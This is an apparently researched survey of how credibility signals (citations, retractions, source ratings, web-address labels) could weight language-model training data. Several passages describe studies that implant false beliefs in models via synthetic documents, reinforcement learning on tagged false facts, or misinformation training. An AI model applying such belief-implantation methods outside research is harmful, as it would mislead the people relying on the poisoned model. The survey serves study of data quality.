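Developers who weight papers by citation count alone, ignoring the sentences that cite them, may favor less reliable research. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined 80 papers from which other teams had repeated an experiment: 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. A paper counted as replicated if the new experiment gave a statistically significant result in the same direction. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year.

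A 2024 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog points out that the press release turned this into "153 times more". The post also objects to sorting papers into two classes by a single significance threshold. A replication can narrowly miss that threshold without giving much evidence against the original. The pattern was weaker on a continuous measure of replication. Findings that replicated at full strength had about 85 fewer citations than findings whose effect vanished, a difference just short of statistical significance.

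Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. They note that experts who bet on the replications predicted the outcomes well, so reviewers could have had the same doubts. Newer evidence from SCORE makes such predictions look less reliable. The programme involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports that predictions by people and machines in the programme had a median correlation of only 0.23 with actual replication.

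Later work on citation counts doesn't confirm the gap. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) reanalysed 139 papers from the same projects and found no relationship between citations and replication in any of the three original fields. In medicine and machine learning, papers that replicated had more citations. Citation counts in the original data average 438 with a standard deviation of about 710, so a few very popular papers can create or hide a gap of 153 citations.

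Raff's reanalysis is limited because it and the original analysis partly compare different papers. Raff couldn't work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had arrived at 80 papers. They had included a paper only if experts had bet on its replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report similar results for a larger set, but concede that the gap in psychology alone is small and not significant.

Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, examined 190 replications, of which 80 succeeded. Citation counts did not predict success, and the data favoured no relationship by about 13 to 1. Some of these replications also appear in the other two studies, so the three are not independent. The safest reading is that highly cited findings are about as likely to replicate as less cited ones.

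Citation counts also respond slowly to failed replications. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, tracked citations to 228 papers before and after a failed replication and estimated that yearly citations fell by 14 per cent, from about 24 to 21. Other developments in psychology may explain some of the fall. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in their smaller sample.

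### How scite labels citations

The best-known attempt to use the sentences is scite, a commercial citation index. Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021) built it from over 25 million full-text articles, which supplied more than 880 million citation statements. The process has three steps:

1. Software finds each citation in an article, extracts the surrounding text and identifies the cited paper.
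2. A deep learning model labels the statement as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. "Contrasting" is scite's current word for disputing.
3. The index displays the surrounding text together with its label.

Brody (2021), in a review of the service, notes that scite also tags each statement with the part of the article it comes from, such as the introduction or the results. To weight papers, a developer would still have to turn the labels into one number per paper. A simple choice is the supporting share of the citations that express a judgement:

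score = supporting / (supporting + contrasting)

Mentions have no effect on it. A paper with 9 supporting citations, 1 contrasting citation and 90 mentions scores 0.9.

Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, compared scite's labels with their own for 98 citations. All the citations came from systematic reviews, which collect the studies on a question, and referred to retracted papers. The last column follows from their published counts and accuracy scores.

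| Label | Given by people | Given by scite | Share of cases scite found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Mentioning | 39 | 96 | 100% |
| Contrasting | 17 | 0 | 0% |

Scite's model classified nearly every citation as a mention and missed all 17 criticisms. The sample was small and covered only one kind of article, and scite may have improved since, but criticism is the most important label for a credibility signal.

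Citations that dispute a paper are also rare, which makes them hard for any classifier to label. After a failed replication, only 12 per cent of the citations that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked acknowledged the failure, and Clark and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 per cent. Disputing citations are presumably rarer still for papers that nobody has tried to replicate. Suppose 10 of a paper's 1,000 citations dispute it. A classifier that finds 6 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will produce about 16 warnings, of which about 10 are false.

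### How many citations a score needs

The table shows three papers with the same score, assuming that one citation in ten expresses a judgement and that the classifier makes no mistakes. The range is a 95 per cent interval for the share of judgements that would support each paper in the long run.

| Supporting | Contrasting | Score | Plausible range | Total citations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
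| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 100 |
| 27 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.97 | 300 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 1,000 |

For a paper with 100 citations, the score can't show whether nearly everyone confirms it or four teams in ten dispute it. In the test by Bakker and colleagues, scite assigned labels to 2 of 98 citations. At that rate, a paper would need about 490 citations to receive even ten labels.

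A contrasting citation carries more information than a supporting one. Suppose 95 per cent of judgements support a finding that would replicate, and 80 per cent support one that would not. Each supporting citation then multiplies the odds that the finding is sound by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, and each contrasting citation multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, so it takes about eight supporting citations to cancel one contrasting citation.

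In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), replications succeeded for 151 of 274 claims, so even odds are a reasonable starting point for that kind of research. Fourteen supporting citations and no contrasting ones would raise the odds to about 11 to 1. If one citation in ten makes a judgement, a paper would again need about 140 citations to receive those fourteen.

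These calculations wrongly treat every citation as an independent opinion. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) compared published findings about how drugs affect genes. Pairs of findings agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9 per cent of the time when their papers shared an author and 88.9 per cent of the time when they did not, so disagreement was about ten times as common between papers without a shared author. A score that counted each research group once would be more informative, though fewer papers would have enough judgements to receive one.

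The same analysis gives the best reason to keep trying to use citation context as a signal. It compared the published claims with a large collection of laboratory experiments and found that claims with more consistent support were more likely to match the experimental results. However, it used the findings themselves, not the sentences in which later papers cited them.

### Citations after a retraction

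Even a perfect classifier can only detect criticism that authors write down. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), cited in Mohasel Arjomandi's *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026), found that only 5.4 per cent of passages citing biomedical papers after their retraction mentioned the retraction. In the sample of citations to retracted papers that Bakker and colleagues labelled by hand, 42 were supporting and 17 were contrasting. This would give those papers a pooled score of 0.71, although some of the citations may predate the retractions.

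Mohasel Arjomandi found that citations decline after retraction but don't stop. He compared 11,788 biomedical papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 in the second year. The retracted papers still averaged about two citations each in that second year. Some of the citing papers may have been finished before the retraction.

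The decline in citations after a retraction may depend on how well known the paper is. In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) tested a model in which people pass on news of a retraction mostly to those who already know the finding. They matched 5,256 retracted papers with others from the same journal, year and discipline that had the same number of citations up to the retraction, then compared the two groups' citations over the next five years.

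Highly cited retracted papers lost more citations, but they also started with more, so the relative decline is the fairer test. That decline was larger for papers with more than 30 earlier citations than for those with 1 to 8 (p = 0.03), but neither group differed significantly from the papers in between. If the pattern is real, obscure retracted papers are the least likely to carry a warning in later literature. They also have too few citations for a score. If one in ten citations expresses a judgement, even a paper with 31 citations, the minimum for the most-cited group in this study, would have only about three judgements.

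### Links to retracted papers as a warning

The works a paper cites can also indicate its credibility. A paper that cites retracted studies may rest on bad evidence or come from the same paper mill as those studies, and the Feet of Clay Detector, a screening tool, already flags such papers. Lou and colleagues found in 2026 that 9.58 per cent of articles with five retracted references had been retracted. However, their analysis was retrospective and included articles that journals had retracted together with the papers they cited.

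Mohasel Arjomandi tested whether the signal predicts later retractions. He took 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023 and counted their references to papers retracted by the end of January 2024. He fixed the scores and the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes, though he did not register the plan with an outside body. He then found that journals had retracted 4,323 of the papers, or 0.041 per cent, from February 2024 to October 2026.

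| References to retracted papers | Retracted later, all papers | Retracted later, without reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035% | 0.036% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| 3 or 4 | 0.83% | 1.52% |
| 5 or more | 0.76% | 2.27% |

Review articles cite many papers and are almost never retracted, which explains why the middle column stops rising. Mohasel Arjomandi separated the reviews from other papers only after seeing the results, and the last figure is based on 10 retractions among 441 papers.

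Papers with at least one retracted reference were 8.8 times as likely to be retracted later as papers with none. Some of this association arises because retractions cluster in particular journals. Within the same journal and year, the odds were still three times as high, and the length of the reference list did not explain the difference. A retracted reference therefore adds information that the journal's name doesn't provide.

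Retracted references are a poor filter for unsound papers. Journals later retracted only 9 of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, and 84 per cent of all later retractions involved papers with none. A developer who filtered out every paper with at least one retracted reference would remove 218,561 papers to catch 683 later retractions, or about 320 for each one caught. Some of the other 319 may also be unsound, since journals had had less than three years to retract them, but many cite retracted work for good reasons or cited it before the retraction.

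Whether retracted references predict later retractions better than a simpler measure, the journal's past retraction rate, depends on timing. In the main test, the top 1,000 papers ranked by journal rate included only 1 that was later retracted. When Mohasel Arjomandi moved the starting date to the end of September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, the top 1,000 included 68 when ranked by journal rate and 11 when ranked by retracted references. For a model that combined the two, fitted on earlier data, the top 1,000 in the main test included 4. Its top 10,000 included 79, slightly more than the 72 for retracted references alone.

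### Prestige, citation cartels and paper mills

Citation counts grow partly because they are already high. Researchers find well-cited papers more easily and feel safer citing them, a process called cumulative advantage. Suppose two equally good papers address the same question, and each new author cites one of them with a probability proportional to its citations so far plus one. Each paper is equally likely to get the first citation, and whichever gets it has a two-in-three chance of getting the next. In the long run, one paper ends up with at least 90 per cent of the citations in a fifth of cases, by luck alone. Scores based on citation context have the same problem, because only the lucky paper collects enough judgements for a reliable score.

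Citation counts depend on reputation as well as luck. Dougherty and Horne cite evidence that counts rise with the size of an author's social network, the author's existing reputation and features of the title, and that women and under-represented minorities receive fewer citations. These influences matter because prestige doesn't seem to go with reliability. In 100 psychology replications, neither the prestige of the first author's institution nor that author's citation count predicted whether a replication succeeded. Across their full set of 190, papers in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of average citations per article, replicated somewhat less often, but the data barely favoured that pattern over no relationship. According to Mohasel Arjomandi, funding from the US National Institutes of Health made no practical difference to how often papers cited work after its retraction.

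Some groups deliberately inflate citation counts. A citation cartel is a set of authors or journals that agree to cite one another, and paper mills can have the papers they sell cite one another too. Mohasel Arjomandi cites a study of 416 paper-mill papers retracted in 2022. About 42 per cent of them had a citation link to another retracted paper, usually also from a mill. In his own data, two retracted paper-mill papers were 1.5 to 1.7 times as likely to belong to the same cluster of the citation network as two comparable papers. For other retracted papers, the ratio was barely above 1.

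Papers on a narrow topic naturally cite each other, so clusters like these don't prove an agreement. But they do show a weakness in labelling sentences, because a paper mill can write as many supporting sentences as it likes. Detecting the clusters requires the network of citations, much as detecting groups of spam sites requires the network of links.

### Missing reference lists

All of these methods depend on identifying the paper a citation refers to, and corpora without reference lists, such as peS2o, lose that information. If a paper reports a failed attempt to reproduce the result in reference 12, the criticism stays in the training text, but the text no longer shows which paper is being criticized. A surname and year help a little, but a model still has to connect them to a separate document where the two may never appear together.

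A developer can compute the signal outside the corpus and attach it to each paper by DOI, but only where citation data exists. Mohasel Arjomandi used data from OpenCitations, a free index that relies on publishers to supply reference lists, but 17 per cent of retracted papers had no match in it. scite also needs the full text, and it had classified only 98 of the 324 citations that Bakker and colleagues looked up.

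Looking for replications directly would avoid classifying thousands of passing mentions. *Automatically Finding and Categorizing Replication Studies* (de Ruiter, 2023) proposes searching the papers that cite the original, since a replication nearly always does, and training a model to tell successful replications from failed ones. But only a small fraction of those papers are replications, and replications also cite work they don't repeat. Many important findings also have no replication. Of the 89 highly cited clinical studies in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, only 24 had a replication that met the paper's criteria.

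## Removing, reweighting or labelling documents

Suppose a developer has a credibility score c(d) from 0 to 1 for every document, based on retraction notices, source ratings or citations. The developer can delete every document below a cutoff, let the weight w(d) rise smoothly with c(d), or keep all the text and put a label with its source or status in front. Deletion and reweighting change how often the model trains on a text, whereas labelling changes only the text's context and so works only if the model learns what the label means.

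### One small corpus under each method

Suppose there are twenty web pages of equal length about whether a herbal tea lowers blood pressure. It does not. Eleven pages are right and nine are wrong. The score is badly wrong for two of the sources. A study with invented data gets 0.90, because it appeared in a respected journal and nobody has discovered the fraud. A nurse's accurate blog gets 0.40, because few people know it.

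| Pages | Number | Score | Content | Share with equal weights | Share after deletion below 0.5 | Share with w = c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 4 | 0.90 | True | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| Study with invented data | 1 | 0.90 | False | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| Newspapers | 5 | 0.70 | True | 25% | 50% | 35% |
| Nurse's blog | 2 | 0.40 | True | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| Tea sellers | 8 | 0.15 | False | 40% | 0% | 12% |
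| All false pages | 9 | | | 45% | 10% | 21% |

Deletion cuts the false share the most, but it removes the nurse's blog completely. If the blog has the only warning that the tea interacts with a heart drug, the model is trained without it. Reweighting keeps the blog at nearly its original share but leaves the tea sellers with 12 per cent. A steeper curve brings the result closer to deletion. With w = c², the false share falls to 14 per cent and the blog's share to under 5 per cent.

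With correct scores for the study (0.15) and the blog (0.90), deletion would leave no false pages, and weighting pages by their scores (w = c) would leave 13 per cent. Deletion therefore works better when the score is right but loses more when it is wrong. Both methods nearly double the fraudulent study's share, because an overrated text gains part of the share that other texts lose.

For labelling, suppose the developer marks the ten pages that score below 0.5 as "low credibility" and gives every page a weight of 1. Let k be how strongly the model absorbs a marked page compared with an unmarked one. The false pages' share of what the model absorbs is then

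false share = (1 + 8k) / (10 + 10k)

If k is 0, the model ignores marked pages and the figure is 10 per cent, the same as with deletion. If k is 1, the label has no effect and the figure is 45 per cent. To match the 21 per cent that w = c achieves, k has to be below about 0.19, so the label must remove more than four fifths of a page's influence. A model that discounts marked pages that heavily will also disregard the nurse. Labelling limits the harm from wrong scores only to the extent that the model ignores the labels, although the model can still learn vocabulary and background facts from marked pages because they stay in the corpus.

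Whether to delete or reweight a document therefore depends on how reliable its score is. A retraction notice that cites fabricated data is seldom wrong, and deleting the paper loses little. Predicted source ratings are much noisier, so a gradual weight is safer than a cutoff. Whether labels are a serious alternative depends on k, and several groups have run relevant experiments.

### How a model could learn trust from labels

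Next-word training can reward a model for treating sources differently, even though it contains no instruction to believe one source more than another. Remembering and using a source's statements lowers the loss if they help predict other documents in the corpus, while using them raises the loss if they conflict with the rest of the corpus. Over many examples, training might therefore change how much a new statement from each source affects the model's later answers.

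Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023). They used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each person. They replaced the people's names with random aliases and marked each definition of an alias with one of two tags, which were also random strings. A definition might consist of a tag, the alias "xyz" and the name Cleopatra.

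1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answer about xyz's occupation was "queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never fitted.
2. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. There were no questions, so nothing but the tag hinted at which definitions to rely on.

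Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 repetitions. The model had predicted both kinds of definition equally well during training, so it was making more use of those tagged reliable when it answered, rather than having memorised them better. Since the tags were meaningless strings, the difference must have come from the first stage. The team calls this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

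One result does not fit the others. In the second stage, the team marked some definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen, and when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot explain this, and it disappeared when they merged the two stages. If it holds more widely, labels may be better at making a model discount bad sources than favour good ones, and a "reliable" label might be no better than no label.

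The team also varied how reliable the tags were. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. When the tags were right for 95 per cent of people, the model relied more on the tag than on the fit, and it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. In the tea example, the model would absorb the fraudulent study and discount the nurse, even where other text in the corpus supports her.

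The cause of the effect is uncertain. After the first stage, a training step on a reliably tagged definition moved the model in a direction more similar to the one the matching questions required. The team thinks this alignment is part of the mechanism but does not know what produces it. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It shrank as the model trained on more examples per step, though general performance also fell. All the language experiments used small artificial datasets.

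#### Agreement with the majority

The closest follow-up, *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), suggests which cues such a model learns to rely on. The researchers invented biographies of 1,000 people, with two conflicting sets of facts for each person. They trained Llama 2 7B on both versions and checked which one it then assigned a higher probability.

The model already had preferences from its original training. It favoured facts written in newspaper style over facts written in the style of a novel in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, and correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5 per cent, where 50 would mean no preference. In a separate set of models, the preference for newspaper style grew with model size. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) similarly reports that the trust a model for images and text placed in eight real news brands tracked their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings.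 Models can evidently learn some outlets' reputations without explicit labels.

Li, Cao and colleagues then created new preferences. They attributed the two versions to invented newspapers and, for some of the people, added neutral texts that supported one newspaper nine times as often as the other. For the remaining people, who had no added texts, the model preferred the version from the newspaper that the texts had usually supported. When the texts supported both newspapers equally, the model had no preference. The same method could erase or reverse the model's preference for newspaper style over the style of novels.

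So the model learned to favour the source that agreed with most of the other text, which may not be the accurate one. This means popularity can still influence which sources the model trusts. If tea sellers published two hundred pages instead of eight, their claims would fit the corpus better than the hospitals' claims, and the model could come to trust text labelled "hospital" less. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain trust by being widespread. Labels therefore depend on deduplication and weighting to first make most of the text accurate.

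### Web addresses in front of documents

Metadata conditioning means placing information about a document, usually its web address, before the text during training. The idea gained support from an experiment with artificial facts in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). Seven eighths of the training data was junk, which sharply reduced how many useful facts a model could store. Adding one special symbol to the useful documents recovered much of the loss. *Physics of Language Models* recommended putting domain names such as wikipedia.org in front of real documents, and described this as a way to mark credible data. However, the useful documents in the experiment contained facts worth storing but were no more accurate than the junk.

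Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labelling on real web pages with a method called MeCo. For the first 90 per cent of training, each document begins with its website's address, which the model reads but is not trained to predict. The last 10 per cent omits the addresses so that the finished model works without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens reached the same average score as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

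The study also sets labelling beside deletion, which few others do.

| Training of the 1.6-billion-parameter model | Average of ten tasks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Keep only the top 70% by quality classifier | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Web addresses as labels (MeCo) | 56.7 | 38.5 |
| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 | 37.8 |

This is a weak test of deletion, because the same classifier had already selected the data. Gao and colleagues say they do not claim that labels always beat selection. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, comes closest to measuring truth. MeCo did best on it, but selection and extra data helped almost as much, and each result comes from a single run.

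*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of label using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. With full web addresses as labels, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the final score of the model trained without labels. Labelling pages with broad topics or with quality scores, rounded to one of three levels, did not speed up training. Combining addresses with quality scores produced a worse model than using no labels.

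The gain from addresses appeared when each question came with five worked examples (47.8 against 46.7) but almost vanished when there were none (46.9 against 46.7). The team also tried to reproduce MeCo but scored no better than with ordinary training, possibly because they used different data and a different test suite.

A few months later, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) revised the finding on quality scores. The researchers rounded the classifier's score to one decimal place instead of a whole number, and a model trained with this finer label also matched the 100-billion-token result with 60 billion tokens. The table gives the average over nine tasks, with five examples per question.

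| Placed before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 |
| Five new tokens with no content | 47.1 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Quality score, one decimal place | 47.3 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |

#### Why faster learning is not better-placed trust

The experiments suggest simpler explanations for these results than models learning which sites to believe. When Gao and colleagues replaced each web address with its own meaningless code, the benefit remained, and they conclude that the label mainly groups documents from the same source. Such grouping could help a model keep a joke site's style apart from an encyclopaedia's, whether or not either is accurate. The five tokens with no content gave nearly half the gain of a full address, although they carried no information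 about any source.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also point out that the end of a full web address is often a short summary of the page, which makes the words that follow easier to predict. The quality scores in both studies measure educational value, not accuracy.

The web address placed before a question at test time affects how accurately MeCo models answer. Accuracy on common-sense questions was 60.9 per cent with factmonster.com, 53.6 with the discussion board 4chan and 54.7 with no address. Factquizmaster.com, which Gao and colleagues made up, also raised accuracy. A made-up site has no record of accuracy, so the model must have been responding to the words in the name.

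None of these studies gave a model conflicting claims from a good source and a bad one and checked which it repeated. That test would measure k, which could stay at 1 even if a model learned much faster.

### Text that comes with a warning

A plain statement that the text is false is a stronger label than a web address. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a warning stops a model from absorbing a claim. The team chose 24 false claims, ranging from obvious errors (gravity weakens with the cube of distance) to plausible ones (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022). For each claim, a model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treated the claim as true. The team then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

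Without a warning, training on the documents usually led the model to adopt the false claim. The model repeated the claim, used it in related tasks and often defended it when another model argued against it. In a further test, every document began with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in the obviously false claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. A more eye-catching warning, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

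The model could interpret the warnings, and it easily identified the documents as untrustworthy when the team showed them to it and asked. Training on the documents still changed its answers.

#### What this means for retraction labels

A retracted study is nearly always plausible, since it passed peer review, so it resembles the claims on which warnings failed. A developer who puts "RETRACTED" at the top of each withdrawn paper without reducing its training weight should not expect the model to discount the findings.

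Two differences make the comparison uncertain. First, the model adopted the false claims only after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, whereas a retracted paper is one document, so the experiment is more relevant to a discredited finding that hundreds of papers and news reports repeat. Second, nothing in the training taught the model what the warning implied. In the experiment with random tags, the model was first trained on many examples in which a tag accompanied wrong answers. A corpus might teach the meaning of a retraction label in the same way if it contained enough retracted claims alongside their corrections, but nobody seems to have tried this.

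The position of the label probably matters. Li, Cao and colleagues found that the model's internal activity separated their two groups of newspapers when a newspaper's name came before a biography, but not when it came after. So a retraction notice at the end of a paper may come too late. Long papers need more than one label, because training software cuts them into pieces. The two studies that tested quality scores as labels used pieces of 4,096 tokens, shorter than an average full paper, and repeated the label before each piece.

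Slocum and colleagues found only one treatment that reliably kept the claims out of the model's normal answers. They rewrote the material as conversations, each opening with a statement that the facts were false and an instruction to pretend otherwise. Once they removed this opening, the model no longer repeated the claims. They suspect that training had tied the claims to role-play and left the model's normal answers unchanged. The same opening helped less on ordinary documents, so it's not a ready solution for a corpus of papers.

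#### Labels that a model reads while answering

Some studies put the label in the prompt, where the model can read it next to the claim. This should be easier than remembering a label from training, but models still differ widely in how they respond to it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong hint and varied the stated reliability of its source. As that reliability rose from 20 to 90 per cent, Gemma went from following the hint 1.3 per cent of the time to 58.6 per cent, while GPT-5.4 went only from 7.4 to 9.6 per cent. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), hints moved two models towards the suggested answer even when the prompt described the source as right 0 per cent of the time, which should have counted against that answer.

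Direct training can make a model follow a label much more closely. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired answers, to teach models to accept whatever a special tag marked as fact. The trained models accepted 74 to 100 per cent of new false claims from two public datasets, including one that the abolitionist Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. Labelling a false claim as fact by mistake therefore does more harm when a model has been trained this way.

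*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) proposes showing a fact-checking system each claim twice during training. The evidence and the right verdict stay the same, but the "high" and "low" reliability labels are correct in one copy and swapped in the other. This is meant to make the system base its verdict on the evidence, and use the labels to set its confidence and decide whether to look for more evidence. Pretraining has no obvious equivalent, because there is no verdict to reward.

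### Whether models need some bad text

Keeping bad text on purpose may also be useful, because a model trained without any propaganda or quackery may fail to recognise it.

The best evidence concerns toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, which contains little toxic text, and added 4chan posts in steps of 5 per cent, up to 25 per cent. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements, and their internal activity separated toxic from harmless text more clearly. A moderate amount of 4chan text also improved general knowledge scores.

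Without further correction, the models trained on 4chan text produced more toxic text. The team then found the internal directions associated with toxicity and steered the models' activity away from them during generation. This worked better on models trained on some 4chan text, and the output was least toxic when that text made up about 10 per cent of the training data. Above that share, toxicity rose again. The finding therefore supports keeping a small amount of toxic text only if the developer also corrects the model afterwards.

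This may not carry over from toxicity to falsehood. Toxicity is visible in the wording, so a model can learn to detect it from examples, but an invented medical result can use the same words as a real one. Keeping conspiracy sites might teach a model what conspiracy theories sound like, but keeping fraudulent trials would not teach it which other trials are fraudulent. The training data would also have to identify the trials that turned out to be false, and the results on warnings suggest that such labels may not be enough.

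In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on unmarked false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. At the higher dose, 1,000, the models gave the false answer to a direct question 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The harm to decisions was much smaller than the direct answers suggest, but in some cases it was larger, so a model's answers to factual questions are not a reliable guide to what it will do.

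Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires that exaggerated the number of people arrested for arson. Some models stopped producing the inflated number but still generated the claim that people had been arrested for arson. The misleading wording led to this claim even when the number in the training text stayed at 24. A filter that checked figures against official records would have passed the posts with that number.

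Concentrated training of this kind exaggerates the effect a few false pages would have in a full corpus. A reasonable compromise is to keep false claims mainly in text that corrects them, such as fact-checks and retraction reports, and to give the original documents little weight. This would preserve most of what a model needs to recognise a false claim, though no experiment has compared it with keeping the originals.

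### The missing training run

No one appears to have published a test of whether selecting or weighting training documents by credibility ratings makes a model more accurate. Studies of weighting use quality scores and benchmarks, studies of web addresses measure speed, and studies of false documents add them to the training data instead of removing them.

*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) is the nearest match. It trained models to answer questions from passages with credibility labels. Replacing automatic labels with correct ones improved the 7-billion-parameter model's exact answers by 14.4 per cent on average over three datasets. But the "correct" labels marked which passages contained the evidence for the answer, so they came close to showing the model where to look. The result is therefore weak evidence about the reputation of sources. The training also took place long after the model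 had learned most of its facts.

The experiment would not need a very large model. A team could take one corpus and one set of source ratings, then train five models of a few billion parameters: one on everything, one with low-rated sites deleted, one with gradual weights, one with labels, and one with the same number of pages deleted at random. The random deletion, which SantaCoder's test of GitHub stars lacked, would separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of having less text. The test questions would have to include claims on which high-rated and low-rated sites disagree, with answers checked by people who had not produced the ratings. Otherwise a model could score well by agreeing with the raters even where they are wrong.

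## How institutional bias enters, and ways to reduce it

Every credibility signal reflects some preference of the institutions behind it. Publishers that investigate misconduct thoroughly have the worst retraction rates, critics accuse NewsGuard of favouring the left, citations go to authors who are already well known, and the most central websites are disproportionately English. Institutional bias is a systematic preference for established, wealthy, English-language or politically favoured sources that their accuracy does not justify. A filter that favours a national health agency over an anonymous blog is therefore biased only if it does so by more than their difference in accuracy justifies. Most audits of filters measure whose text the filters remove but not whether that text was accurate, so they cannot establish bias on their own.

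### Whose text the filters favour

A quality classifier gives high scores to pages that resemble its reference set, so the social make-up of that set affects the weights. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* by rebuilding GPT-3's filter from its published description and training it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from random Common Crawl pages. The reference set was narrow, since one per cent of OpenWebText's 311,000 domains supplied 75 per cent of its documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* supplying the most.

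The team then scored 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Student newspapers make a good test because the genre and the writers' ages vary little, while the neighbourhoods vary a lot. The table gives each factor's estimated effect on a school's average score in a model of 968 schools, holding the other factors constant.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score (percentage points) |
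|---|---|
| Fully urban county instead of fully rural | 6.9 |
| Public school instead of private | 1.5 |
| Four times as many students | 1.2 |
| Local homes worth twice as much | 1.0 |
| 17 points more local adults with a degree | 1.0 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. By these estimates, a school in a fully urban county where 60 per cent of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20 per cent do and homes are worth a quarter as much. But all the factors together explain only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, and an article's subject matters far more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

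Gururangan and colleagues found no evidence that the filter's preference for wealthy, urban writers came with better accuracy, which might have made it tolerable. Its scores did not differ significantly between about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and with this many articles a large difference would have been obvious. The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, so this shows a mismatch with one rater's view of accuracy. The filter also agreed poorly with other human judgements. Its scores for 12,100 English-language exam essays correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks, and it scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

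In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined ten filters and a much wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used software to extract the owners' interests, occupations and locations. For most of the filters, they simulated two rules: dropping the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, and keeping only the highest-scoring tenth. If a filter treated all occupations alike, each occupation would lose 10 per cent of its pages under the first rule and keep 10 per cent under the second. With a GPT-3-style classifier, home inspectors lost 33 per cent of their pages under the first rule, and news correspondents kept 38 per cent of theirs under the second.

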